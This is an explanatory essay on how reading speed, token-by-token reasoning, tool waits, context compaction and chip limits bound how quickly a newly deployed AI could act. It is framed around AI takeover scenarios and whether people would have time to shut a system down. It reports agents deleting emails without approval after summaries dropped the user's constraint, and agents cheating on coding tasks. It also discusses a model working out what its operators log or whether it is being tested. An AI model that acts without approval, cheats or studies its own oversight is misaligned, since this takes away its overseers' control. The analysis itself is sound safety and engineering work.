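# How far serial thinking time and inference speed limit a newly deployed AI

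## The assumption of instant decision, and where delay can arise

Inference is the running of a trained AI model on new input, and inference speed is how fast the model turns that input into output. Serial thinking time is the time spent on steps that each need the result of the previous one, so adding more machines does little to shorten it. Together they set a minimum time between a new AI system's first input and its first effect on the world.

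Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI treat that floor as zero or close to it. The assumption is that soon after its operators switch it on, an advanced AI has absorbed all the relevant information, worked out its best plan and committed to it. If that is right, nobody will ever catch the system with a half-formed plan, and any safeguard has to be in place before the system is switched on. If it is wrong, people might notice and react while the system is still reading, reasoning or waiting for something. Whether they have time to shut it down depends heavily on whether "soon" means a second, an afternoon or a month.

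### Who claimed what

Few of the writers credited with this assumption held it literally. Most later arguments descend from one that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

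Good doesn't say how long the explosion would take when he states the argument, but much of the surrounding text concerns things that take time. He expected computers to reach pulse speeds a million times the brain's, and still thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. He expected people to teach it by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. He also pointed out that a rational agent, even a machine, has to allow for the resources it uses in handling information, "including theorizing".

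The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came closest to describing a literal instant. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that superhuman intelligence would mean throwing away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". But he was describing how the change would look to humans, and later in the essay he wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such machine wakes up. He also doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

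Readers often take Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) as a parable of instant deduction. A human civilization much cleverer than ours receives a message in the flickering of stars, one bit per second. Each frame holds about 4.2 million bits and takes a month and a half to arrive, and the next frame comes ten years later. From a handful of frames, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The humans represent an AI, and the senders represent its slow and not very intelligent builders.

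Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein extracted far less from his observations than they contained, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. This is a claim about how many observations a mind needs, and it leaves open how much computing the mind does between them. The humans in his story get ten years per frame.

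In the story, three alien days pass between the first exchange with the aliens and working nanotechnology in their world. For the humans, that is half a billion years, or about 1,900 years per alien second. The century or so that they spend on the aliens' version of the protein-folding problem takes about a twentieth of an alien second. The humans spend most of the story waiting, many of them frozen. It takes half an hour of conversation to learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to grant internet access. The humans then wait for physics papers to arrive "bit by slow bit", for laboratories to make proteins to order, and for a dupe to mix vials that came in the mail.

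Retellings leave this out. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* reproduces a LessWrong wiki summary that compares the feat to the first human who ever saw an apple fall grasping the law of its motion "on the instant", a claim that does not appear in Yudkowsky's story.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard name "speed superintelligence" to a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the best-known passage, in which a brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Each of these tasks still takes some time. Physical events also don't speed up with the mind. In the same passage, the fast mind watches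 a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though at 10,000 times human speed a half-second fall would seem to last about an hour and a half. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that such a mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Even Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, lasts minutes, hours or days, according to *Superintelligence 6* in the same series.

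A stronger version of the speed claim is based on hardware. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes a hypothetical brain-like machine that computes each thought in about a thousand clock cycles, at billions of cycles per second. It would experience a subjective year every thirty seconds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar comparison between transistors and neurons, but as a bound on what is physically possible, not a prediction. The book's fictional AI, Sable, relies heavily on many copies thinking in parallel.

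The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the popular version of this assumption in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more hours, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a nanodevice. Kelly calls the underlying mistake "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that experiments on living cells take days, months or years, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

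Kelly's objection is strong wherever the answer depends on a measurement nobody has made, and weaker where the data already exist. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes by computation, though it was trained on decades of laboratory measurements. Kelly also concedes that a superhuman AI would speed science up. More recent writing tends not to assume instant decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of decisions arriving far faster than human institutions can normally handle, a concern that applies even if those decisions aren't instant.

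### What happens when a language model gets a task

Good had to guess how the machine would work. Today's leading systems are built around large language models, and we can follow one from the start of a task and see where the time goes.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Michael Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* describes two very different stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes its input (the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far). It can process all these tokens in parallel, usually in a single step. The length of this stage determines how long the user waits for the first token of output. The system keeps intermediate results from prefill in a memory store called the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

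In the second stage, called decode, the model generates its output. Each forward pass, which is one run through all the model's layers, produces one token. The system appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next. The model cannot generate token 500 before token 499, because token 499 is part of the input for token 500.

On difficult tasks, most of what the model writes is its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces token by token before it answers or acts. It can settle a simple question in a single forward pass with no written reasoning, but it generally works through long arguments during decode.

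Developers connect models to tools so that the text they produce can have effects outside the machine. Suppose someone asks such a system to fix a fault in a program. After some reasoning, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as "run the tests". Ordinary software around the model carries out the call, and that stream of reasoning usually pauses until the results come back. The software then adds the results to the model's context window (the text the model can process at one time), which requires another round of prefill before decode resumes. The model reasons about what failed, edits a file and calls for the tests again, repeating this for perhaps dozens of rounds.

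A system like this doesn't make a decision at a single moment. It may write a plan in its chain of thought and overturn it within the next few hundred tokens. It commits to the plan when it starts making tool calls, and often only when it makes the first irreversible one.

### Latency, throughput and parallel work

Latency is the time between asking for something and getting it. Throughput is how much a group of chips produces per second across all the streams it serves. Confusing the two can easily lead to the false conclusion that machines think a million times faster than people.

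*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from the period when Nvidia's H100 was the newest AI chip, notes that synapses fire up to about 100 times a second while a graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second, but that no useful piece of work finishes in one tick. On Nvidia's older A100, a matrix multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least about 100 microseconds. A model with around 100 layers needs some 200 of these in a row for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds. That allows 50 tokens per second in a single stream, which engineers call output speed. The chips can serve many other streams in the same 20 milliseconds, so throughput is far higher. A comment on the post converts 50 tokens per second to roughly 20 words per second, against about one for a fast human typist, so the model's advantage is real but far short of a millionfold.

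The figure of 50 reflected the hardware and software of its day and is now out of date. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, starts from a demonstration by the chip maker Cerebras at 1,500 tokens per second and lists ten ways to cut latency further, from terser reasoning to chips with one model's weights wired into them. Gwern would not be surprised to see a programming task that took 1.5 seconds come down to about 10 milliseconds. The distinction that the old figure illustrated still holds, because buying more chips raises throughput much more easily than it raises output speed.

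Whether throughput can substitute for speed depends on the task. Work is parallel when its parts can be done without each other's results, and serial when they can't. *Superintelligence 5* gives an everyday example in which a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

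### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument about parallel computers that applies to any task in which only a part gets faster. Its usual form is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part you can speed up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole task. If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s. S is the original time divided by the new total.

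Suppose a dinner needs 30 minutes of chopping and then 60 minutes in the oven. Chopping is a third of the 90 minutes, so p = 1/3. A cook who chops ten times faster finishes chopping in 3 minutes and has dinner ready in 63. The overall speedup is 90/63, or about 1.43, which matches the formula S = 1/(2/3 + 1/30). Even with infinitely fast chopping, dinner still takes an hour. In general, as s grows without limit, S approaches an upper limit of 1/(1 − p).

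The law assumes that the task stays the same. A cook who can chop very fast might cut everything so small that it needs only 20 minutes in the oven, and then the old value of p no longer applies.

### Adding up the delay

For an AI system working through the loop of reasoning and tool calls, the total delay is a sum:

T = T(reading) + T(reasoning) + T(acting) + T(waiting)

Reading time is the time prefill takes. Reasoning time is the number of tokens in the chain of thought divided by the output speed. Acting time is the time to write and send the tool call, or to carry out whatever the system does itself. Waiting time is the time until the system gets what it needs from outside to continue, such as a test run, a reply to an email, a laboratory result, or a person's approval.

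A step delays a task only if it is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps and waits that sets the shortest time in which the whole task can finish. If a system starts three tests at once and they take 10, 20 and 48 seconds, the wait is 48 seconds. Reasoning can also be moved off the critical path. Gwern suggests that while a model waits for a user's answer, it could work out a response to each of the most likely answers and have the right one ready when the answer arrives.

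The sum also needs a starting point, and "newly deployed" can mean either released to the public or first used inside the company that built the system. Weeks or months may separate the two, and a model that is new to customers may already have read internal documents, run experiments and written code for its developers. Vinge guessed that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers involved, which would mean counting from first internal use. Under either definition, the system starts with what it learned in training, so some of the work of "absorbing all the relevant information" happens before it is deployed.

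In an invented but plausible example, the program repair takes ten rounds. In each round the system reads for 1 second, reasons for 10 seconds (1,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second), spends 1 second writing its tool call and waits 48 seconds for the tests. Each round therefore takes a minute, and the job takes ten minutes. The model accounts for 12 of the 60 seconds in each round, so p = 0.2. If the model were a thousand times faster at everything it does, the job would still take eight minutes. If the tests took only 3 seconds, p would be 0.8, and the same improvement would make the job almost five times faster.

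Yudkowsky and Kelly address different parts of this sum. Kelly argues that the cell or the collider sets the length of each wait, however fast the mind thinks. Yudkowsky argues that a better mind needs fewer observations, and so fewer waits. Amdahl's law can't settle Yudkowsky's claim, because it takes the number of rounds as given. In the repair job, a model that thinks a thousand times faster saves just under two minutes, while a model of ordinary speed that finds the fault in five rounds instead of ten saves five minutes.

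## How fast a model reads, and how much it can hold

In the program repair, the model spent one second of each round reading. This reading step, called prefill, is fast because the whole input is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel within each layer. The layers still run one after another, and once an input is long enough to keep the chips fully busy, each additional token adds time.

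How much time a longer input adds depends partly on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of the text as it processes a token. In full attention, each layer compares every token with all the earlier ones. An input of n tokens therefore needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per layer, which is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Doubling the input roughly quadruples this work but only doubles the work the model does on each token separately.

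Developers can reduce the computation by restricting what each token can access. In sliding-window attention, a token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running memory of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. In sparse attention, a token can still reach any part of the text, but the model selects a small share of it to compare. All three have drawbacks. For example, a memory of fixed size can't hold every detail of a text of unlimited length, so many models keep some layers of full attention. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, two Chinese model families with three linear layers for every full one. This ratio cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter.

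### Timing the closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish designs at this level of detail, so in 2026 Epoch AI timed their models from outside. It measured time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. For long inputs this is mostly prefill, though it also includes network delays and queueing.

Epoch AI sent each model stretches of text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, at lengths from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply. A new 16-digit number near the start of each prompt prevented the provider from reusing work from an earlier request. Epoch AI shuffled the order of the lengths so that a busy spell on the servers wouldn't distort the comparison, and then fitted a curve to the times:

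T = a + bx + cx²

T is the time in seconds and x is the input length in millions of tokens. a covers fixed overheads, b covers the time that grows in proportion to length, and c covers the curvature that full attention would produce. The last column gives the fitted time for 850,000 tokens.

| Model | a | b | c | Time for 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 11 s |
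| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 18 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.48 | 20.48 | 11.63 | 27 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | 11 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | 20 s |

The GPT curves clearly bend upward, while Sonnet 5's is almost straight. Opus 5's also looks almost straight, but its timings were so noisy that c could plausibly lie anywhere between about −6 and 10, a range that includes Terra's value. Epoch AI infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models than in the GPT models.

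At the lengths people can use today, a model whose reading time grows in a straight line can still be slower than one whose reading time curves upward. Opus 5, for example, takes longer than GPT-5.6 Sol at 850,000 tokens. The two kinds of model differ in how much time extra text adds. Another 10,000 tokens adds 0.07 seconds for Terra at 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million, while for Sonnet 5 it adds 0.13 seconds at either length. Developers can also flatten the curve from one version to the next, as with GPT-6.1 Sol, which has 59% less curvature than GPT-6 Sol.

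For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, an input of 850,000 tokens works out as

T = 1.48 + 20.48 × 0.85 + 11.63 × 0.85² = 1.48 + 17.41 + 8.40 ≈ 27 seconds.

The quadratic term contributes less than a third of that. At ten million tokens it would contribute 85%, and the total would be 1,369 seconds, or about 23 minutes. No model in the table accepts an input that long. Epoch AI treats its extrapolations to ten million tokens as a stress test, since a system built for such inputs might behave quite differently.

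The model reads 850,000 tokens in 27 seconds, or about 31,000 per second. At that rate, *The Great Gatsby*, at roughly 64,000 tokens, would take about two seconds, so Bostrom's picture of a mind that reads a book in a few seconds already describes a commercial product. But a single stream would need about 15 years to read 15 trillion tokens, the size of a web-scale training corpus. It would also have to read the corpus in almost 18 million separate pieces, and could not directly compare tokens from different pieces. Many copies working in parallel could finish far sooner. A more realistic job for a newly deployed system might be reading a company's archive of a billion tokens, which would take one stream about nine hours.

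Within a task, an agent rarely has to reread its whole history. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a speed test built from agents' real coding work. In this test, the system reuses more than 95% of the input from the key-value cache and needs prefill only for the rest.

### What fits in the window, and how well models use it

GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a million tokens for that model and its successor, Fable 5.1. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens and the King James Old Testament at about 802,000. Either would fit in a single input to GPT-6 Astra, but the Old and New Testaments together would not.

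A model may not be able to use all of the text that fits in its window. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight kinds of task, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24% lower when the test ran to a million tokens than when it stopped at 128,000. The loss ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 with its reasoning off. Part of the loss comes from window size, because the testers cut the middle out of any input that was too long for a model. Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, while its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt barely changed.

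Retrieval has improved quickly since then. In one standard test, the model must pick out the right item from eight related ones hidden in a long text. On inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch announcement.

But finding a planted item is one of the easier tasks with a long text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (July 2026) reports that several leading models did well on synthetic inputs of 128,000 tokens, but that performance collapsed for all of them as the questions got harder. Length also makes models less reliable on simpler questions. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths were less accurate with 128,000 tokens of documents than with 32,000. Most also invented answers more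 often when asked about things the documents never mentioned, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3% to 12%. Most of this evidence comes from models weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so today's best systems may lose less accuracy as texts get longer.

A model can avoid much of the problem by reading selectively. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ordinary command-line tools to search them. Across seven sets of tasks, accuracy was never more than 0.4 percentage points lower than when the same model had the whole input in its context window, and in one case it was 40 points higher. The amount of text the model processed hardly grew with the length of the documents.

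A model reads a whole document in parallel, but it searches one in a series of steps, using each result to choose where to look next. Searching saves a great deal of computing but may add several rounds of tool calls to the critical path. It also depends on the answer being in only a few places. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent built on the older GPT-5 that summarized as it went. The agent scored 70.5 on a web-research test and 0.1 on one where the answer depended on almost every line of the input.

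### What an agent loses when it summarizes

An agent that works for long enough will fill any context window. The software around it then usually prompts the model to summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, removes 90–99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and what the model keeps can vary from one run to the next.

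*KVMem* (2026) explains why some loss is unavoidable. Because summaries are so much shorter than histories, some different histories must have the same summary. If a later question has different answers under two such histories, a model that has only the summary can't reliably answer it in both cases. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that records coin tosses. A summary of limited size will eventually drop some of the results, and then the agent can't say how those tosses came out.

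Their remedy is to keep the full record in a file the agent can search. OpenAI has built something similar into Codex, its coding agent, where GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. This works well when the model can detect that something is missing, such as a toss, but it may have no reason to search for a rule it has forgotten.

Compaction does little harm on most benchmarks. When Belcak and colleagues forced a summary after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol still fixed 82.4% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 84.4% when it kept its full history. Salle and colleagues had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and starting compaction earlier made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents' work was on disk, so they could recover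 most of what they had lost by rereading their own files.

Summaries were much worse at keeping rules. In the program-rebuilding tasks, the instructions had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex, whose typical summary left out nearly all of them. The lost rules don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

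In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model, to suggest emails for deletion, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In wider tests, mostly on small models, only 17% of such instructions survived compaction. A separate program that copied out the user's constraints and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90%.

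These two kinds of loss have opposite effects on delay. An agent that has lost a fact spends extra time finding it again. The user's instruction "don't act until I tell you to" required the agent to wait for a person before acting. When that instruction was lost from the summary, the agent moved faster because it no longer waited.

### What the model already knows, and what it has to find out

A new system doesn't need 15 years to learn what is on the web, because it did most of that reading in training, spread over many chips. What it learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights hold a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, law and programming, and a fair amount about how companies and people usually behave, though they don't store the corpus word for word. Using this knowledge takes no reading time, because the model draws on it in every forward pass. GPT-6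 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search is little help.

To this extent, the assumption of instant absorption is right. It fails for facts that were not in the training data, including many that a plan depends on.

A newly deployed model has to look up recent events. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on April 30, 2026, more than four months before its launch, and the gap widens for as long as the model stays in use. The model can fill this gap by searching the web, and it scores 91.5% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. But each search is a tool call, and the model has to wait for the result.

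Private records take longer because the system also needs access to them. A model can't learn from public text what is in one company's mailboxes or how its servers are set up. With permission to read these records, it might need hours for the whole archive, or minutes for the relevant part if it can work out which part that is.

A model's own situation is the most awkward case. Its training data can describe earlier models and common ways of deploying them, but not the details of this deployment, such as which tools the operators have connected, what they log, or whether the current task is a test. Some of this will be in the model's instructions, and it has to infer or investigate the rest. Models still make mistakes even about what they can do, although in one OpenAI evaluation GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities and access.

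Yudkowsky's point about needing fewer observations applies here. A model that knows how companies generally protect their servers might need to read only a few configuration files to work out how a particular company protects its own. If it skips the files and relies on the general pattern, it saves a few seconds of reading but risks basing its plan on a wrong guess.

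## How fast a model produces its reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol reads a long document at about 47,000 tokens per second but writes at about 54 on OpenAI's standard service. It writes its reasoning at the slower rate, so output speed largely determines how long a newly deployed model takes to think through a problem. At 54 tokens per second, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about three minutes. At 750, the fastest speed OpenAI offers for the same model, it takes 13 seconds.

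### One step of decode

To produce a token, the chips run the most recent token through every layer of the model in order. A layer consists mainly of large tables of weights, and the chips multiply their current representation of the token by each table in turn. There are far too many weights to fit in the part of an ordinary chip that does the arithmetic, so the chip must fetch them again from the memory beside it for every token. It then uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. Fetching the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the part that does the arithmetic is idle for most of the step.

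Providers usually split each layer across several chips. Each chip computes its share, and the chips must exchange and combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, and the process repeats for the next token.

Memory bandwidth alone limits how fast a model can produce tokens. Suppose a model must read 100 GB of weights for each token, and a chip's memory delivers 8 TB per second, about the rate of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reading the weights takes 100 GB ÷ 8 TB/s = 12.5 milliseconds, which allows at most 80 tokens per second. Eight such chips can each read an eighth of the weights in about 1.6 milliseconds, which allows at most 640 tokens per second, ignoring the time needed to exchange results.

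Only the active weights, those the model uses for the current token, count here. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and selects a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion weights may use only a few percent of them for each token, so it can be much faster than a model of the same size that uses them all.

The chips also have to fetch the key-value cache, which grows with the context. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated how much data this adds for Mistral Large 2, an open model with 244 GB of weights. Its cache takes about 360 KB per token of context, so with 100,000 tokens of context the chips must fetch an extra 36 GB for each token they write. An agent deep into a long task will therefore tend to write more slowly than it did at the start. Newer designs reduce the problem.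 DeepSeek-V3's cache, for example, takes only about 60 KB per token.

### Why large batches are cheap and slow

Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can apply it to many users' tokens in the same pass. Providers therefore group requests into batches. For a model on a single chip with short inputs, Erdil gives the time per token as

t = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, and b the number of streams in the batch. The first term is the time to fetch the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so only the longer time matters.

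The two terms are equal when b = pC/2B. For Nvidia's H100, with two bytes per weight, that is about 300 streams. Adding users up to that point takes no extra time. In the 100 GB example, one chip could write 80 tokens per second for a single user, or for each of 100 users at a hundredth of the cost per token.

In practice, larger batches slow every stream down. The chips have to fetch a separate key-value cache for each stream, and the amount of data they exchange after each multiplication grows in proportion to the batch size. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens also need different experts. If the model uses one expert in 32 and the choices are random, each pass reads about 3% of the expert weights for a single stream, 64% for a batch of 32, and 98% for a batch of 128.

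A provider can therefore run the same chips to produce many tokens cheaply or a few tokens quickly. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra reflect this trade-off. A million output tokens cost $50 at the standard rate, $25 through the Batch and Flex services, and $100 in Fast mode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed.

### Why more chips eventually make it slower

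If splitting a model over eight chips helps so much, a rich developer might try splitting it over eight thousand. Erdil's analysis shows why this fails. With the best batch size, and ignoring limits on how much data the network can carry, the time per token on G chips is roughly

t = 2Lrh(√G − 1) + pN/(GB)

L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges per layer (usually four), and h is the time a message takes to hop from one chip to the next, which Erdil puts at about a microsecond. The square root appears because a table of weights is best split in both directions, so each exchange involves about √G chips. Adding chips reduces the second term but increases the first.

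The table applies this formula to the 100 GB model, assuming it has 100 layers.

| Chips | Fetching weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0 ms | 80 |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 1.5 ms | 331 |
| 10 | 1.3 ms | 1.7 ms | 336 |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 5.6 ms | 173 |

On eight chips, memory alone would allow 640 tokens per second, but communication between the chips halves that. Speed peaks at about ten chips, and 64 chips are only about half as fast as ten. Erdil's own calculations for the H100 give a maximum of 966 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B on 11 chips and 234 for Llama 3 70B on 26. For GPT-4, whose design he took from an outside report, the maximum was 56 tokens per second on 173 chips.

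As a rule of thumb, a model's maximum output speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, at least for models that use all their weights for every token. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion weights and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both predictions were in line with the speeds leading providers achieved on Nvidia chips at the time.

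Doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20% or less for short inputs, because the exchanges take as long as before. The number of layers matters more than their width, since each layer adds another round of exchanges.

Erdil's full model includes four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the fixed delay in each exchange, however little data it carries). It also accounts for mixtures of experts, long contexts, and a start-up delay of about 7 microseconds for each exchange. Without the limit on network bandwidth, the fastest service would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. With that limit, the range is much wider, because providers have to keep the exchanges short by using small batches, which leave the processors idle.

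Erdil's full inference model predicts a maximum speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3. A commercially sensible setup would serve 247 streams at 116 tokens per second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. To reproduce the speeds that providers actually chose, Erdil had to assume that customers value a token about eight times as much when it arrives at twice the speed. If he is right, providers have a strong incentive to offer faster services even when those services are much less efficient.

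### Older forecasts and the speeds of 2026

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an earlier post by Erdil, is the source of the old figure of 50 tokens per second, or 20 milliseconds per forward pass. That figure assumed that every matrix multiplication would keep the chip busy. But the same post gives 4.5 microseconds as the minimum time for any matrix multiplication on an A100. At that speed, the 200 multiplications in a pass would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens per second. So 50 was a reasonable estimate of the speed providers could reach while using their chips efficiently, but not a hard limit.

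In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, forecast how fast language models would produce text in 2030. He took 380 words per minute as the speed of human thought, and GPT-4 was then writing at about that speed. His median forecast was five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. The median is about 42 tokens per second, at three quarters of a word per token.

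Steinhardt also argued that a provider could make a model k² times faster by accepting a k-fold loss of throughput. With k = 5, a model running at five times human speed would become 25 times faster and reach 125 times human speed, or about 1,060 tokens per second. The argument relies on splitting each multiplication over many more chips. Erdil's later work shows that this stops helping once exchanging data between chips takes up most of the time.

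By 2026, ordinary services had passed the median forecast, and the fastest ones were close to the higher figure. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, which OpenAI describes as up to 14 times the standard speed. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on Cerebras's blog, Er (2026) reports that the service is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in Fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens per second, respectively.

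Two months earlier, Xiaomi had passed 1,000 tokens per second with MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model with a trillion weights, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026). The model ran on one ordinary server with eight graphics chips and peaked at 1,200 tokens per second. Mercury 2 was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in July 2026, at 939 tokens per second, and the next fastest reached 436.

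| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of 380 words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast mode | about 150 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 111 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | over 1,000 | 118 |

Xiaomi charges three times its standard price for roughly ten times the speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, a tenfold increase in speed would reduce throughput by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The price and throughput factors are close, but this may be a coincidence, since prices don't track costs exactly and much of Xiaomi's speed gain came from techniques that the rule leaves out.

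Fast services have since spread to newer models. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced in October that GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode runs up to eight times faster than its standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If its standard speed is close to Sol's, that would be about 430 tokens per second. In November, OpenAI extended Ultrafast to GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra and opened it to individual subscribers paying $200 or $500 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The cloud company Gimlet is aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware (Lagonsin, 2026, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*).

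Models near the frontier became available at such high speeds in 2026, but other models had run that fast earlier. Willison (2026) recalls showing Llama 3.1 70B running at 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware in October 2024.

Standard speeds have risen much less, and providers seem to have used most of their gains to serve more people and larger models. In a 2026 estimate of how many users the world's chips could serve, Epoch AI assumed that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, below Erdil's earlier figure. But total capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity.

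### How the fast services work

*Speculative decoding* gets more than one token from each pass through the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in parallel, much as it would read a prompt. The software accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the large model gives the token and q is the probability the small model gave it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution. The resulting text provably has the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone, so the method does not reduce quality.

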